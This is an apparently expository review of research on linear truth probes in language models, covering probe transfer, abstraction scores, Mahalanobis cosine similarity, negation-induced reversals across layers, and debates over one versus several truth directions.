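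Marks and Tegmark proposed an explanation of this kind for their own results. They suggested that truth correlates with the label in the same way on every dataset, while the correlation between close association and the label changes sign from one dataset to another. In LLaMA-2-13B, they found that true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds separate in the same direction, which in the toy model means that the truth feature has become stronger than the competing one.

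The toy model also shows why a truth signal that flips under negation is hard to tell from word association. Let c be +1 for affirmed statements and −1 for negated ones. Then a = t·c for both kinds of statement, so the two descriptions of the second entry give identical activations and transfer scores.

### Two domains with nothing in common

A probe can also fail to transfer when there is no competing feature. In another toy model, the activation is t·u₁ for a city statement and t·u₂ for a chat answer, where t is 1 if the statement or answer is true and −1 if it is false, and u₁ and u₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. A difference-in-means probe trained on cities has the direction 2u₁. Its score for every chat answer is 2t(u₁·u₂) = 0, so its AUROC on chat answers is 0.5.

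Joint training on equal numbers of examples from the two domains gives the direction u₁ + u₂. This probe scores every true example 1 and every false example −1 in both domains, although the domains share no truth feature by construction. Its success therefore proves that one direction can classify both datasets, but not that the model has a common representation of truth or uses one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the directions of their own joint probes may also be sums of domain-specific ones.

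Noise weakens a probe that sums the directions for several domains, because the probe picks up noise along each direction. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, a probe for one domain has an AUROC of 0.998, a joint probe for two domains 0.977, and a joint probe for ten domains with mutually orthogonal directions 0.81. With little noise, the drop would be hard to notice. Testing the probe on a domain left out of training is more informative, because u₁ + u₂ would perform at chance on a third domain with its own orthogonal direction.

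### The abstraction score

Real directions are rarely identical, opposite or exactly orthogonal. Yang and colleagues measure how well a concept's directions agree across two contexts with what they call its abstraction score. Let u_A be the difference between the concept's class means in context A, and u_B the same difference in context B. The score is their cosine:

α = (u_A·u_B) / (‖u_A‖ ‖u_B‖)

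where ‖u‖ is the length of u. A score of 1 means that the two directions are the same, 0 that they are orthogonal, and −1 that they are opposite.

Yang and colleagues then derive how often a difference-in-means probe from context A makes mistakes in context B. Along the probe's direction, the two classes in B are ‖u_B‖α apart. With the threshold halfway between them, each class mean lies ‖u_B‖α/2 from the threshold. If the scores within each class are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation σ_B, the error rate is

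P(error) ≈ Φ(−‖u_B‖α / 2σ_B)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The proposition moves the threshold to the midpoint of the target classes, so an old threshold could do worse.

For example, suppose that ‖u_B‖/2σ_B = 3. The error rate is 0.1% at α = 1, 7% at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 0, and 96% at α = −0.6. A probe can transfer well even when the two directions are 60 degrees apart, if the target classes are well separated. The error rate depends on the size of the class difference and the noise along the probe as well as the alignment of the directions.

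Both toy models fit this scheme. Two domains with orthogonal directions have α = 0. For affirmed and negated statements, the truth directions are 2(s_t, s_a) and 2(s_t, −s_a), which gives

α = (s_t² − s_a²) / (s_t² + s_a²)

This is −0.6 when association is the stronger feature and 0.6 when truth is.

Yang and colleagues obtain the same expression for any two binary properties, such as shape and colour, whose contributions to the activations are orthogonal. In this example, s_t corresponds to the part of the shape direction that stays constant, and s_a to the part that changes sign with colour. They also analyse how α changes during training in a simplified linear network. If either the inputs or the training targets have no component that changes sign with context, α ends at 1. Otherwise it may settle below 1, even if it was higher earlier in training.

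Their theory also predicts that common non-linear functions inside a network weaken this alignment. They tested this in Google's Gemma 4 E2B on 18 bilingual concepts, such as English versus Spanish, each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". When they replaced one non-linear function just before the probed activations with a function that leaves its input unchanged, α rose for all 18 concepts. Probe transfer improved or stayed the same for 17 of them, but accuracy rose by only about 1 percentage point on average. This supports the prediction but does not show that the function is a major cause of transfer failures.

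### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes counts every dimension of activation space equally, including dimensions along which the activations hardly vary. A probe's weights in those dimensions barely affect its scores, but they can make two probes look very different.

Two probes with directions (1, 10) and (1, −10) give almost the same scores if the first entry of the activations has variance 1, the second has variance 0.0001, and the two entries are uncorrelated. This is true even though the ordinary cosine between the directions is −0.98, which makes the probes seem nearly opposite.

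Ying and colleagues avoid this problem with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the target data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

w_A is the probe trained on the source data and w_B is a probe trained on the target data. In the two-entry example, the formula gives 0.98. It is also the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores across the target examples, because w_AᵀΣw_B is the covariance of those scores and the two square roots are their standard deviations.

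Across pairs of truth and lying datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine between probe weights explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while one on the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The activations had 8,192 entries, but most of their variation lay in fewer than 100 dimensions. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs, including one with a transfer AUROC of 0.99 and another with 0.60. Nearly orthogonal probe weights are therefore poor evidence that a model has separate truth features.

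#### Why the relationship is almost a straight line

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derived the relationship between AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine mathematically. Let s be the distance between the mean scores of the two target classes, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. If the classes are equally large and their scores are normally distributed, then AUROC = Φ(s/√2). If the best possible probe also separates the target classes by many standard deviations, the Mahalanobis cosine with that probe is close to s/√(4 + s²). AUROC and the cosine both rise steeply near s = 0 and level off at similar rates.

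| Separation s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

When the Mahalanobis cosine is near zero, the AUROC is about 0.5 plus 0.56 times the cosine. A negative cosine therefore gives an AUROC below 0.5, which means the probe reverses.

They also repeated the measurement with three language models, several layers, and datasets for gender classification and general language tasks. R² was above 0.93 in every case, while for the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06. The fit was worse when the conditions of the proof were not met. R² fell to 0.79 with difference-in-means probes and to 0.83 with the within-class covariance instead of the full covariance. In simulated data, weakly separated classes reduced it to 0.67 and unequal class sizes to 0.84.

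The close fit is less surprising once we read the cosine as a correlation between the two probes' scores. In these datasets, the target probe separated its classes so widely that its scores were almost a copy of the labels. The source probe's correlation with those scores was therefore nearly the same as its correlation with the labels, which measures much the same thing as AUROC.

Calculating the Mahalanobis cosine also requires labelled target data to train w_B, and anyone with those labels could measure the AUROC directly. The cosine explains how a transfer score depends on geometry, but a high value is not independent evidence that the two probes detect the same concept, because probes for different concepts will also have a high cosine if those concepts coincide in the target data.

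### How logistic regression tilts away from a feature

A probe's direction depends on how the researcher fits the probe. Logistic regression can find a direction that differs from the feature's own, even when nothing else correlates with the label. Marks and Tegmark describe how this can happen when truth and an unrelated feature vary independently but their directions are not orthogonal.

Let truth contribute t·(1, 0) and f contribute f·(0.6, 0.8), where f is also +1 or −1. True statements have activations (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8), and false ones have (−0.4, 0.8) and (−1.6, −0.8). Averaging within each class cancels f's contribution, so the difference in means is (2, 0), which points along the truth direction.

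Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches the line that leaves the widest gap between two separable classes. Here the direction perpendicular to that line is (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees from truth and orthogonal to f. Because changes in f no longer affect the classifier's score, the closest source points are 0.8 from the dividing line, compared with 0.4 for the difference-in-means probe.

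Which direction transfers better depends on what changes in the target data:

- If f becomes three times as strong, the difference-in-means probe scores statements in proportion to t + 1.8f, and its AUROC falls to 0.75. Logistic regression still ranks them perfectly.
- If f disappears and a new, independent feature g contributes g·(0, 2), the logistic-regression probe scores statements as 0.8t − 1.2g. Its AUROC falls to 0.75, while the difference-in-means probe ranks them perfectly.

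Experiments have not shown that either difference in means or logistic regression generally transfers better. In Marks and Tegmark's tests, difference in means transferred about as accurately as logistic regression in the two larger LLaMA-2 models and worse in the smallest. Ying and colleagues compared both methods with linear discriminant analysis and chose logistic regression because it gave the best average transfer between their basic truth datasets. A probe that classifies more accurately does not necessarily estimate a feature's direction better, which may be why Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means directions steered the model more effectively than their logistic regression directions.

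Neither logistic regression nor difference in means can separate truth from association if the two always agree in the source data. In the first toy model, all true source statements have the activation (1, 2) and all false ones (−1, −2), so both methods return the same direction, which mixes truth with association. Logistic regression has an advantage once the training data include some negated statements. Without a penalty on large weights, it approaches the pure truth direction even if negated statements are a small minority, whereas difference in means needs the right balance of negated and non-negated statements.

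### The XOR argument

In 2024, Sam Marks made an argument that seemed to imply that linear probes should almost never transfer. It concerns the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. If a model encodes two features along separate directions, their four combinations form the corners of a rectangle. A straight line can cut off one corner, so a linear probe can read "both" or "at least one" from those two directions alone. The XOR is true at two diagonally opposite corners, which no straight line can separate from the other two, so a linear probe can read it only if the model encodes it along another direction.

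Marks found such directions where the model had no obvious use for them. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of affirmed and negated city statements and ran them through LLaMA-2-13B. A linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both.

Suppose models encode XORs of this kind for most pairs of features. Let t be truth and b another property, such as whether the text is about geography, each written as +1 or −1. Their XOR is the product t·b, apart from its sign. If every source statement is about geography, b = 1 and t·b = t, so the probe gives weight to the directions for both t and t·b. If no target statement is about geography, b = −1 and t·b = −t. If the two directions are equally strong, their contributions cancel and the probe performs at chance.

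This is the first toy model with t·b in place of association. The consequences are worse because b was constant in the source data and so did not correlate with truth. A researcher could therefore balance the dataset for every known rival to truth and still get a contaminated probe. Any change of topic, language or format could make the probe fail, and nobody can balance a dataset for every property a model might encode.

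However, probes often do transfer. Marks found that a truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked on the "Bob" statements. The usual reply to his argument is that XOR directions exist but are weak. In his data, the features for "Alice" and "not" appeared in the three directions of greatest variation, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth direction onwards.

Because strengths are squared in the toy model, one weak XOR does little harm. The abstraction score is 0.6 if the XOR is half as strong as truth, and 0.98 if it is a tenth as strong. Many weak XORs could add up, though. If 100 properties changed between source and target, and the XOR of each with truth were a tenth as strong as truth, the combined effect of the XORs would cancel truth completely.

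*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) offers an explanation of why the directions exist and are weak. Newgas trained a small network on 100 inputs, with only a few active at once, to compute whether both inputs in each possible pair were active. The network learned to spread every calculation across all of its neurons. As a by-product, a linear readout could also recover other functions of each pair, including XOR, which the network hadn't been trained to compute.

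A probe needs much larger weights to read the XOR than to read one of the original inputs. In a simplified version of the circuit that Newgas describes, reading an input requires total weights of no more than 4 on each group of neurons, while reading the XOR requires up to 13. A probe with a penalty on large weights will therefore favour the original feature when both fit the labels. This makes Marks's two findings compatible, although a small network trained on one artificial task cannot show how strong XORs are in a language model.

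A model may also encode a particular XOR strongly because it is useful. Starting a statement with "Alice" doesn't affect its truth, but "not" changes the truth of whatever it applies to, so combining negation with other features helps in understanding the sentence. The truth probes in Marks's experiment transferred much less reliably from affirmed to negated statements than from "Alice" to "Bob".

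## Negated statements and the probes that reversed

Truth probes have had trouble with the word "not" almost since researchers began training them. Several groups have studied this failure, often using the same statements about cities, and by 2026 they had traced it layer by layer through a model. This makes it a good case for judging whether a transfer failure can identify the concept a probe detects.

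### Classifiers that failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained some of the first truth classifiers. They reasoned that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true in order to predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a text is likely to call this a misconception. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, trained a classifier on the activations for five topics, and tested it on the sixth. With activations from the middle layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the classifier correctly labelled an average of 83% of the statements on the unseen topic. It was a small neural network with three hidden layers, which made it more flexible than a linear probe.

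They also checked whether the classifier was just detecting probable sentences. OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, gives "The Earth is flat" a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", but the classifier scored the first at 0.03 and the second at 0.62, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The comparison included two negated sentences, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", and both correctly received low scores. But because both are false, a classifier that treated negation as a sign of falsehood would also have scored them low.

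In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran the missing test. They rebuilt the classifiers for the 60-layer LLaMA-30B, keeping the best of ten for each dataset and layer, and negated statements about science and companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on statements about each of these topics. For the first two columns of scores, they trained the classifiers only on affirmative statements about other topics. For the last column, they added affirmative statements about the tested topic and negated statements about the other of these two topics.

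| Topic | Layer | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |
| Science | 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Science | 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Companies | 52 | 74% | 43% | 60% |
| Companies | 56 | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| Companies | 60 | 72% | 56% | 57% |

Without the extra training, five of the six accuracies on negated statements were below 50%. Even with it, the classifiers did poorly, although they had seen the affirmative version of every test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original classifiers had probably learned some other feature that coincides with truth in the training data. One candidate they listed was "true and contains no negation". A classifier that detected this property would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time, so this property does not explain an accuracy of 37%.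 Scores that low suggest a partial reversal, in which something made the true negated statements look false and the false ones look true.

The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues failed in a different way. A probe can give a statement and its negation consistent scores by scoring every affirmative sentence 1 and every negated one 0, whether or not they are true. At the last layer the probe did roughly this, scoring affirmative sentences 0.97 on average and negated ones 0.04, and its accuracy was 55%. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by standardising the activations of the two groups separately, but that did not work on these sentences. The model thus carried a strong signal for the presence of "not", which is a different feature from whatever made the supervised classifiers reverse.

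### A feature that agrees with truth and then opposes it

To find the feature behind the reversals, Marks and Tegmark built pairs of datasets in which a property that correlated positively with truth in one would correlate negatively with it in the other. They paired their statements about cities and about the meanings of Spanish words with negated versions, and "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y".

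An obvious possibility was that the probes detected probable text rather than truth. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations, but −0.63 for negated cities and −0.89 for negated translations. To see how a probe for probable text would behave, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual passages that ended in either the likeliest next token or the hundredth likeliest. These probes were accurate on translations but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Probes trained on affirmative and negated cities together did well whether true statements tended to be probable or improbable, so the models must linearly encode something relevant to truth beyond the probability of the text.

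Despite this result, a probe trained on affirmative cities alone might still rely on probability. We can roughly predict how a pure probability probe would perform from the correlations. If log probabilities are normally distributed within each class, a correlation of 0.85 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99, and one of −0.63 to about 0.13. The probe should therefore reverse on negated cities, ranking only about one true-false pair in eight correctly.

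Marks and Tegmark suggested that the competing feature was close association. To support this, they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation and compared how true and false statements separated in each dataset. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the cities and negated cities datasets. The two directions were at right angles around layer 12 and the same in later layers.

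The toy model with two features predicts this sequence if truth gradually becomes stronger than association. The abstraction score then starts near −1, passes through 0 when the two features are equally strong, and ends near 1. Two truth directions can therefore be at right angles because both datasets share two equally strong features, even if the model does not handle affirmative and negated statements separately.

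The number comparisons had opposite directions in the 13B model and a shared direction in the 70B model. In the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties, and that a single model may also move from surface features to abstract ones as it processes a sentence. However, these plots show only two dimensions of activation space, and "close association" is a hypothesis about what the competing feature is.

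If a conflicting feature is the problem, adding negated city statements to the training data should also improve transfer, as it did in the toy model. These statements would help little if the probe only needed more facts, because they contain the same facts as the affirmative ones. Average transfer did improve, but mostly because the probes became better at negated translations, so they might only have learned to deal with the word "not".

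The number comparisons are more informative because they have little in common with the other datasets. Training on "smaller than" statements as well as "larger than" statements also improved average transfer. In the two larger models, every kind of probe trained on both comparisons was more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. The training data contained no translations, so the probes cannot have succeeded by combining a direction for translations with one for numbers. These results are still as consistent with the models representing common belief as with them representing truth.

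### One general direction and one that flips

In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler described the conflict with two directions. One separates true from false statements in the same way whether they are affirmative or negated. The other also separates them, but with true and false reversed for negated statements. They found both directions in several Llama and Gemma models.

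Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, computes the two directions from four groups of statements. Let t_A be the mean activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false affirmative ones, and t_N the same difference for negated statements. Up to scaling, the general direction t_G and the polarity-dependent direction t_P are

t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2 and t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2

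It follows that t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P. A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction t_A. On negated statements, its mean score for true statements minus its mean score for false ones is

t_A·t_N = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

The probe reverses whenever t_P is longer than t_G. This is the same condition as in the toy model, with t_P in place of association.

Vicidomini measured both directions at layer 14, about halfway through the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, so if these two vectors are about equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

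At the same layer, the general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated facts. So the activations on which one probe reversed also contained a direction that ranked the same kind of fact correctly.

The polarity-dependent direction was also the more prominent of the two. Vicidomini pooled the activation differences between true and false statements from affirmative and negated pairs, without marking which pairs were negated, and found the single direction that accounted for most of these differences. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. An unsupervised search for the main difference between true and false statements in this model would therefore have found a direction that fails on half of those statements.

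The direction t_P tracks the XOR of truth and negation, which in these sentences is the same as word association. Some researchers call it the "polarity direction", a name that is easy to misread as meaning that it detects only negation. A probe that detected only the word "not" would give all negated statements about the same score, so its AUROC on them would be about 0.5. Calculating t_P measures the strength of the conflicting signal but does not identify the signal.

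There is also limited reason to call the general direction general. Averaging t_A and t_N cancels whatever changes sign under negation and keeps everything else that matches the labels. It would keep a feature that tracked common belief, or one that tracked truth only in English.

### Stronger models reverse less often

If reversal occurs when the general direction is too weak, models with a clearer representation of truth should transfer better from affirmative to negated statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight Llama models in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. For each of six topics, they trained classifiers on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions.

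| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues found that the choice of probe made almost no difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, whether they used logistic regression, difference in means, a support vector machine (a classifier that leaves the widest gap between the classes) or a small neural network. They therefore dispute that inadequate probes caused the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported. They think weaker models do not represent truth consistently across negation, and that simple probes find the truth direction when a model has a clear one.

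Both sides could be right. A probe trained on affirmative statements may detect association because association is the stronger feature in that model, so the failure would depend on both the model and the training data. But Bao and colleagues go too far if they infer from the failures of affirmative-only probes that a weaker model has no consistent truth direction. Qwen2.5-1.5B would have failed their test badly, even though a general direction worked well on its negated facts.

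Their measure of success also doesn't distinguish a reversal from a lack of signal. They count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so 0.51 is a success, while 0.49 (almost no signal) and 0.02 (an almost complete reversal) are both failures. The trend is still informative, because a model that goes from success on no topics to success on six has clearly changed, but the counts do not show how strong the competing feature is.

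Another limitation is that they read each model at only one layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the variation within each class. For Llama-2-13B this was layer 13, close to the depth at which Marks and Tegmark had found that the directions separating true from false statements were perpendicular for cities and negated cities. For the two Llama-3.1-8B models, it was layer 12 or 13 of 32. Mixed results across topics are expected at a depth where neither truth nor its competitor dominates. The counts might have been quite different a few layers earlier or later.

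### The reversal disappears partway through Llama-3.1-8B

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate logistic-regression probe on the affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reading the activation at the final full stop. They then tested each probe on the negated versions at the same layer.

The probes ranked new affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, so those scores alone gave no reason to prefer a later layer. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC close to 0. By the middle layers, probes trained only on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones.

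Poulis and colleagues then calculated how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of the two directions that Bürger and colleagues described.

| Layer | Polarity-dependent direction | General direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 38% | about 10% |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% |
| 16 | declining | larger of the two |

If we treat these shares as the squared strengths in the toy model, the abstraction score is about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. When the classes are well separated, a score of −0.6 is enough to reverse the probe's ranking almost completely, which matches the observed AUROC. The calculation is approximate, partly because these probes used logistic regression instead of difference in means. The two directions also leave about half of the truth-related variation unexplained at layer 7 and a third at layer 12.

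Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed. Poulis and colleagues therefore interpret the balanced two-dimensional pattern as a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Probes trained on city statements support this interpretation. Those from early layers pointed in different directions from one another, while those from later layers were much more alike, with a sharp change in the middle of the model.

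They describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity and say the model has not yet computed a truth direction at that depth. Their measurements do not quite establish either claim. A probe that detected only polarity would score about 0.5 on the negated statements, but these probes scored close to 0. And the general direction already accounts for about 10% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, which might be enough for a probe to use.

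Training a probe at layer 7 on affirmative and negated statements together could test whether the layer encodes more than association and the presence of "not". If the activations linearly encoded only those two features, truth would be their XOR, which no linear probe can read from them. If the probe succeeded on new statements of both kinds, the layer would have to contain further information about truth.

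#### How the model combines "not" with the rest of the sentence

Other research suggests why the reversal might depend on depth. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and traced the role of attention, the mechanism that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention first brings information about "not" to the word it negates. In the middle layers, the model builds a representation of the whole negated phrase and moves it to the end of the prompt, where it favours answers such as "mammal".

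A probe that reads the end of a sentence at an early layer may therefore detect the association between Paris and France before the model has applied "not" to it. However, this study used unfinished sentences as prompts, while the truth probes read complete statements, so the same steps may not happen at exactly the same layers.

Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on 95% of the affirmative prompts but on only about 50% of the negated ones, with errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet adding the negation shifted the model's preference in the right direction for 97% of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which makes words associated with the negated phrase more likely again. When they blocked attention to the rest of the prompt in a chosen layer and all later ones, accuracy on negated prompts rose to as much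 as 68%. In all six models they tested, the best layer to start from was in the second half of the model.

A language model can process negation correctly and still answer based on association, so a wrong answer to a negated question does not show that the model failed to represent the negation.

### What a reversal at one layer identifies

A researcher who tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only at layer 7 would find that the probe's AUROC was almost 1 on affirmative statements about cities and almost 0 on negated ones. This would be strong evidence that the probe had not found a constant truth direction, and that conclusion would be correct. But it would be wrong to also conclude that the model represents association instead of truth, because a probe trained on the same affirmative statements several layers later transfers well.

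The early reversal also gives some evidence about which competing feature the probe detects. Association is a little more likely than text probability, because in LLaMA-2-70B the correlation between text probability and truth in negated cities was too weak to produce an AUROC near 0. Association is also a simpler explanation for a reversal by layer 4 than a truth signal that flips under negation, although such a signal would fit the scores perfectly. The model can register an association between two names without using "not", but it would have to work out whether a negated statement was true before it could encode that truth with the opposite sign. Surprising truths such as "Panama hats come from Ecuador" would provide a direct test.

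Inserting "not" also makes a sentence longer and changes its wording, which could affect a probe regardless of meaning. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) controlled for this in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* by replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". They used a version of the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues on pairs of harmful and harmless statements. In models whose internal representations consistently distinguished harmful from harmless statements, the replacement made the scores worse, so the meaning of "not" had contributed to the results. The same control would be easy to add to the city statements. If a probe's scores changed as much with "ttt" as with "not", the failure would be weak evidence about negation.

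It is less clear how far the pattern across layers applies to other models. Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, reading only the final token, and found that instructions in the prompt and harder tasks also affect truth directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reversal was still almost complete halfway through the model. In LLaMA-30B, Levinstein and Herrmann found accuracies below chance in the last nine layers, where the account based on Llama-3.1-8B would predict good transfer. Their classifiers were non-linear, their statements were more varied, and they read the last word instead of the full stop. Any of these differences might explain the result, as might the late return of associations that Zhou and colleagues observed. Testing linear probes at every layer of LLaMA-30B, at both the last word and the full stop, would help separate these explanations.

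## One truth direction or several

A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can detect truth in both. Researchers disagree about what happens when the task changes more, for example from recalling a fact to solving a sum, or from stating a fact to agreeing with a mistaken user. Some conclude from failed transfer that language models have several separate representations of truth. Others think the models also have one shared across tasks, which a probe trained on a single task tends to miss.

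Researchers who argue for one truth direction and those who argue for several have often studied different properties. Marks and Tegmark showed models prewritten statements and labelled each one true or false. Much of the evidence for several directions comes instead from probes that predict whether a model's own answer to a question is correct. Such a probe might detect that the model believes its answer, but it might also detect that the question was easy or the answer short. Even a probe that detected the model's beliefs perfectly would have an AUROC below 1 on this task, because models sometimes believe their wrong answers.

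### Error detectors that stay within one skill

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to detect errors in answers from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Their ten datasets included trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and film reviews. The probes worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes at that position had AUROCs of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the best measure based only on the model's output probabilities.

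Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets. Most scores were above 0.5, but each score was the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so that a reversed signal would also count. Such a score cannot fall below 0.5 even for a random direction, and a complete reversal counts as perfect transfer. Despite this generous scoring, the transferred probes rarely beat the output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly transfers between datasets that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues concluded that truthfulness is "skill-specific" and that models encode several notions of truth.

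This result matters for anyone planning to use an error detector on a new kind of task, but it is weaker evidence about what the model encodes. A transferred probe and the output probabilities can have the same AUROC while detecting different errors, so equal scores do not show that the probe only measures the model's confidence. A better test would be whether the two together predict errors better than the probabilities alone. The scoring also doesn't show which failures were reversals, and a reversal would suggest a competing feature.

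### Nearly orthogonal probes

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) looked for a geometric reason why probes fail to transfer. They trained logistic-regression probes on correct and incorrect answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Three of their seven datasets test general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), two test mathematics, one tests biology and one tests reading comprehension. The general-knowledge probes worked on one another's data, while the biology and mathematics probes mostly worked only on their own.

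In Qwen, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well to each other, had a similarity above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59, so cosine similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these probes. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Fitted weights are not random, but a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 could still reflect a real shared component. Probes that transfer well can also have an ordinary cosine near zero, as the comparison with the Mahalanobis cosine showed.

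Azizian and colleagues also fitted sparse probes, using a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared fewer than 15% of the entries they used. But when several entries carry the same information, a probe trained with this penalty may use only one of them, and noise can determine which. Two probes can therefore read the same information from different entries.

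In a more informative experiment, Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on a seventh. These probes did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh task alone. On average they accepted 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones, so some signal carried over, but not enough to rely on. A more flexible classifier, which chose among 16 small neural networks for each input, transferred no better. No weighted sum of the other six tasks' directions matched the seventh task's own probe, even when the researchers used labelled data from that task to choose the weights.

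### Training on 41 datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, suspected that earlier probes had failed because their training data were too narrow. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, trained a probe on 41 datasets from 14 of those kinds, and tested it on the other eight, which covered short-answer questions, summarisation and choosing the right ending for a passage. For comparison, they trained another probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives accuracies for LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

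| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82% | 77% |
| TruthfulQA | the eight test datasets | 54% | 51% |
| 41 datasets from other kinds of task | the eight test datasets | 69% | 70% |
| All datasets, including the eight | the eight test datasets | 79% | 72% |

Liu and colleagues found that the variety of the data mattered far more than the amount. Accuracy generally rose as they added tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. With Mistral-7B, the difference-in-means probe reached 77% accuracy on the unseen tasks, compared with 65% for asking the model directly whether each answer was correct.

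Some of this accuracy may come from style rather than truth, because GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many of the datasets and a probe could have learned to recognise its writing. Style cannot explain all of it, because the multiple-choice datasets came with their own wrong options, and the difference-in-means probe was still 73% accurate on Story Cloze and 71% on COPA, which are both multiple-choice. Liu and colleagues also built the probe's input by joining outputs from parts of several layers. Their "hyperplane" therefore spans several layers, and the result does not show that any single layer has a shared truth direction.

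Liu and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues got more similar results than their titles suggest. In both papers, a probe trained on other tasks did better than chance on a new task but worse than a probe trained on the new task itself. Liu and colleagues emphasised the improvement over earlier probes, while Azizian and colleagues emphasised the remaining gap between the two kinds of probe.

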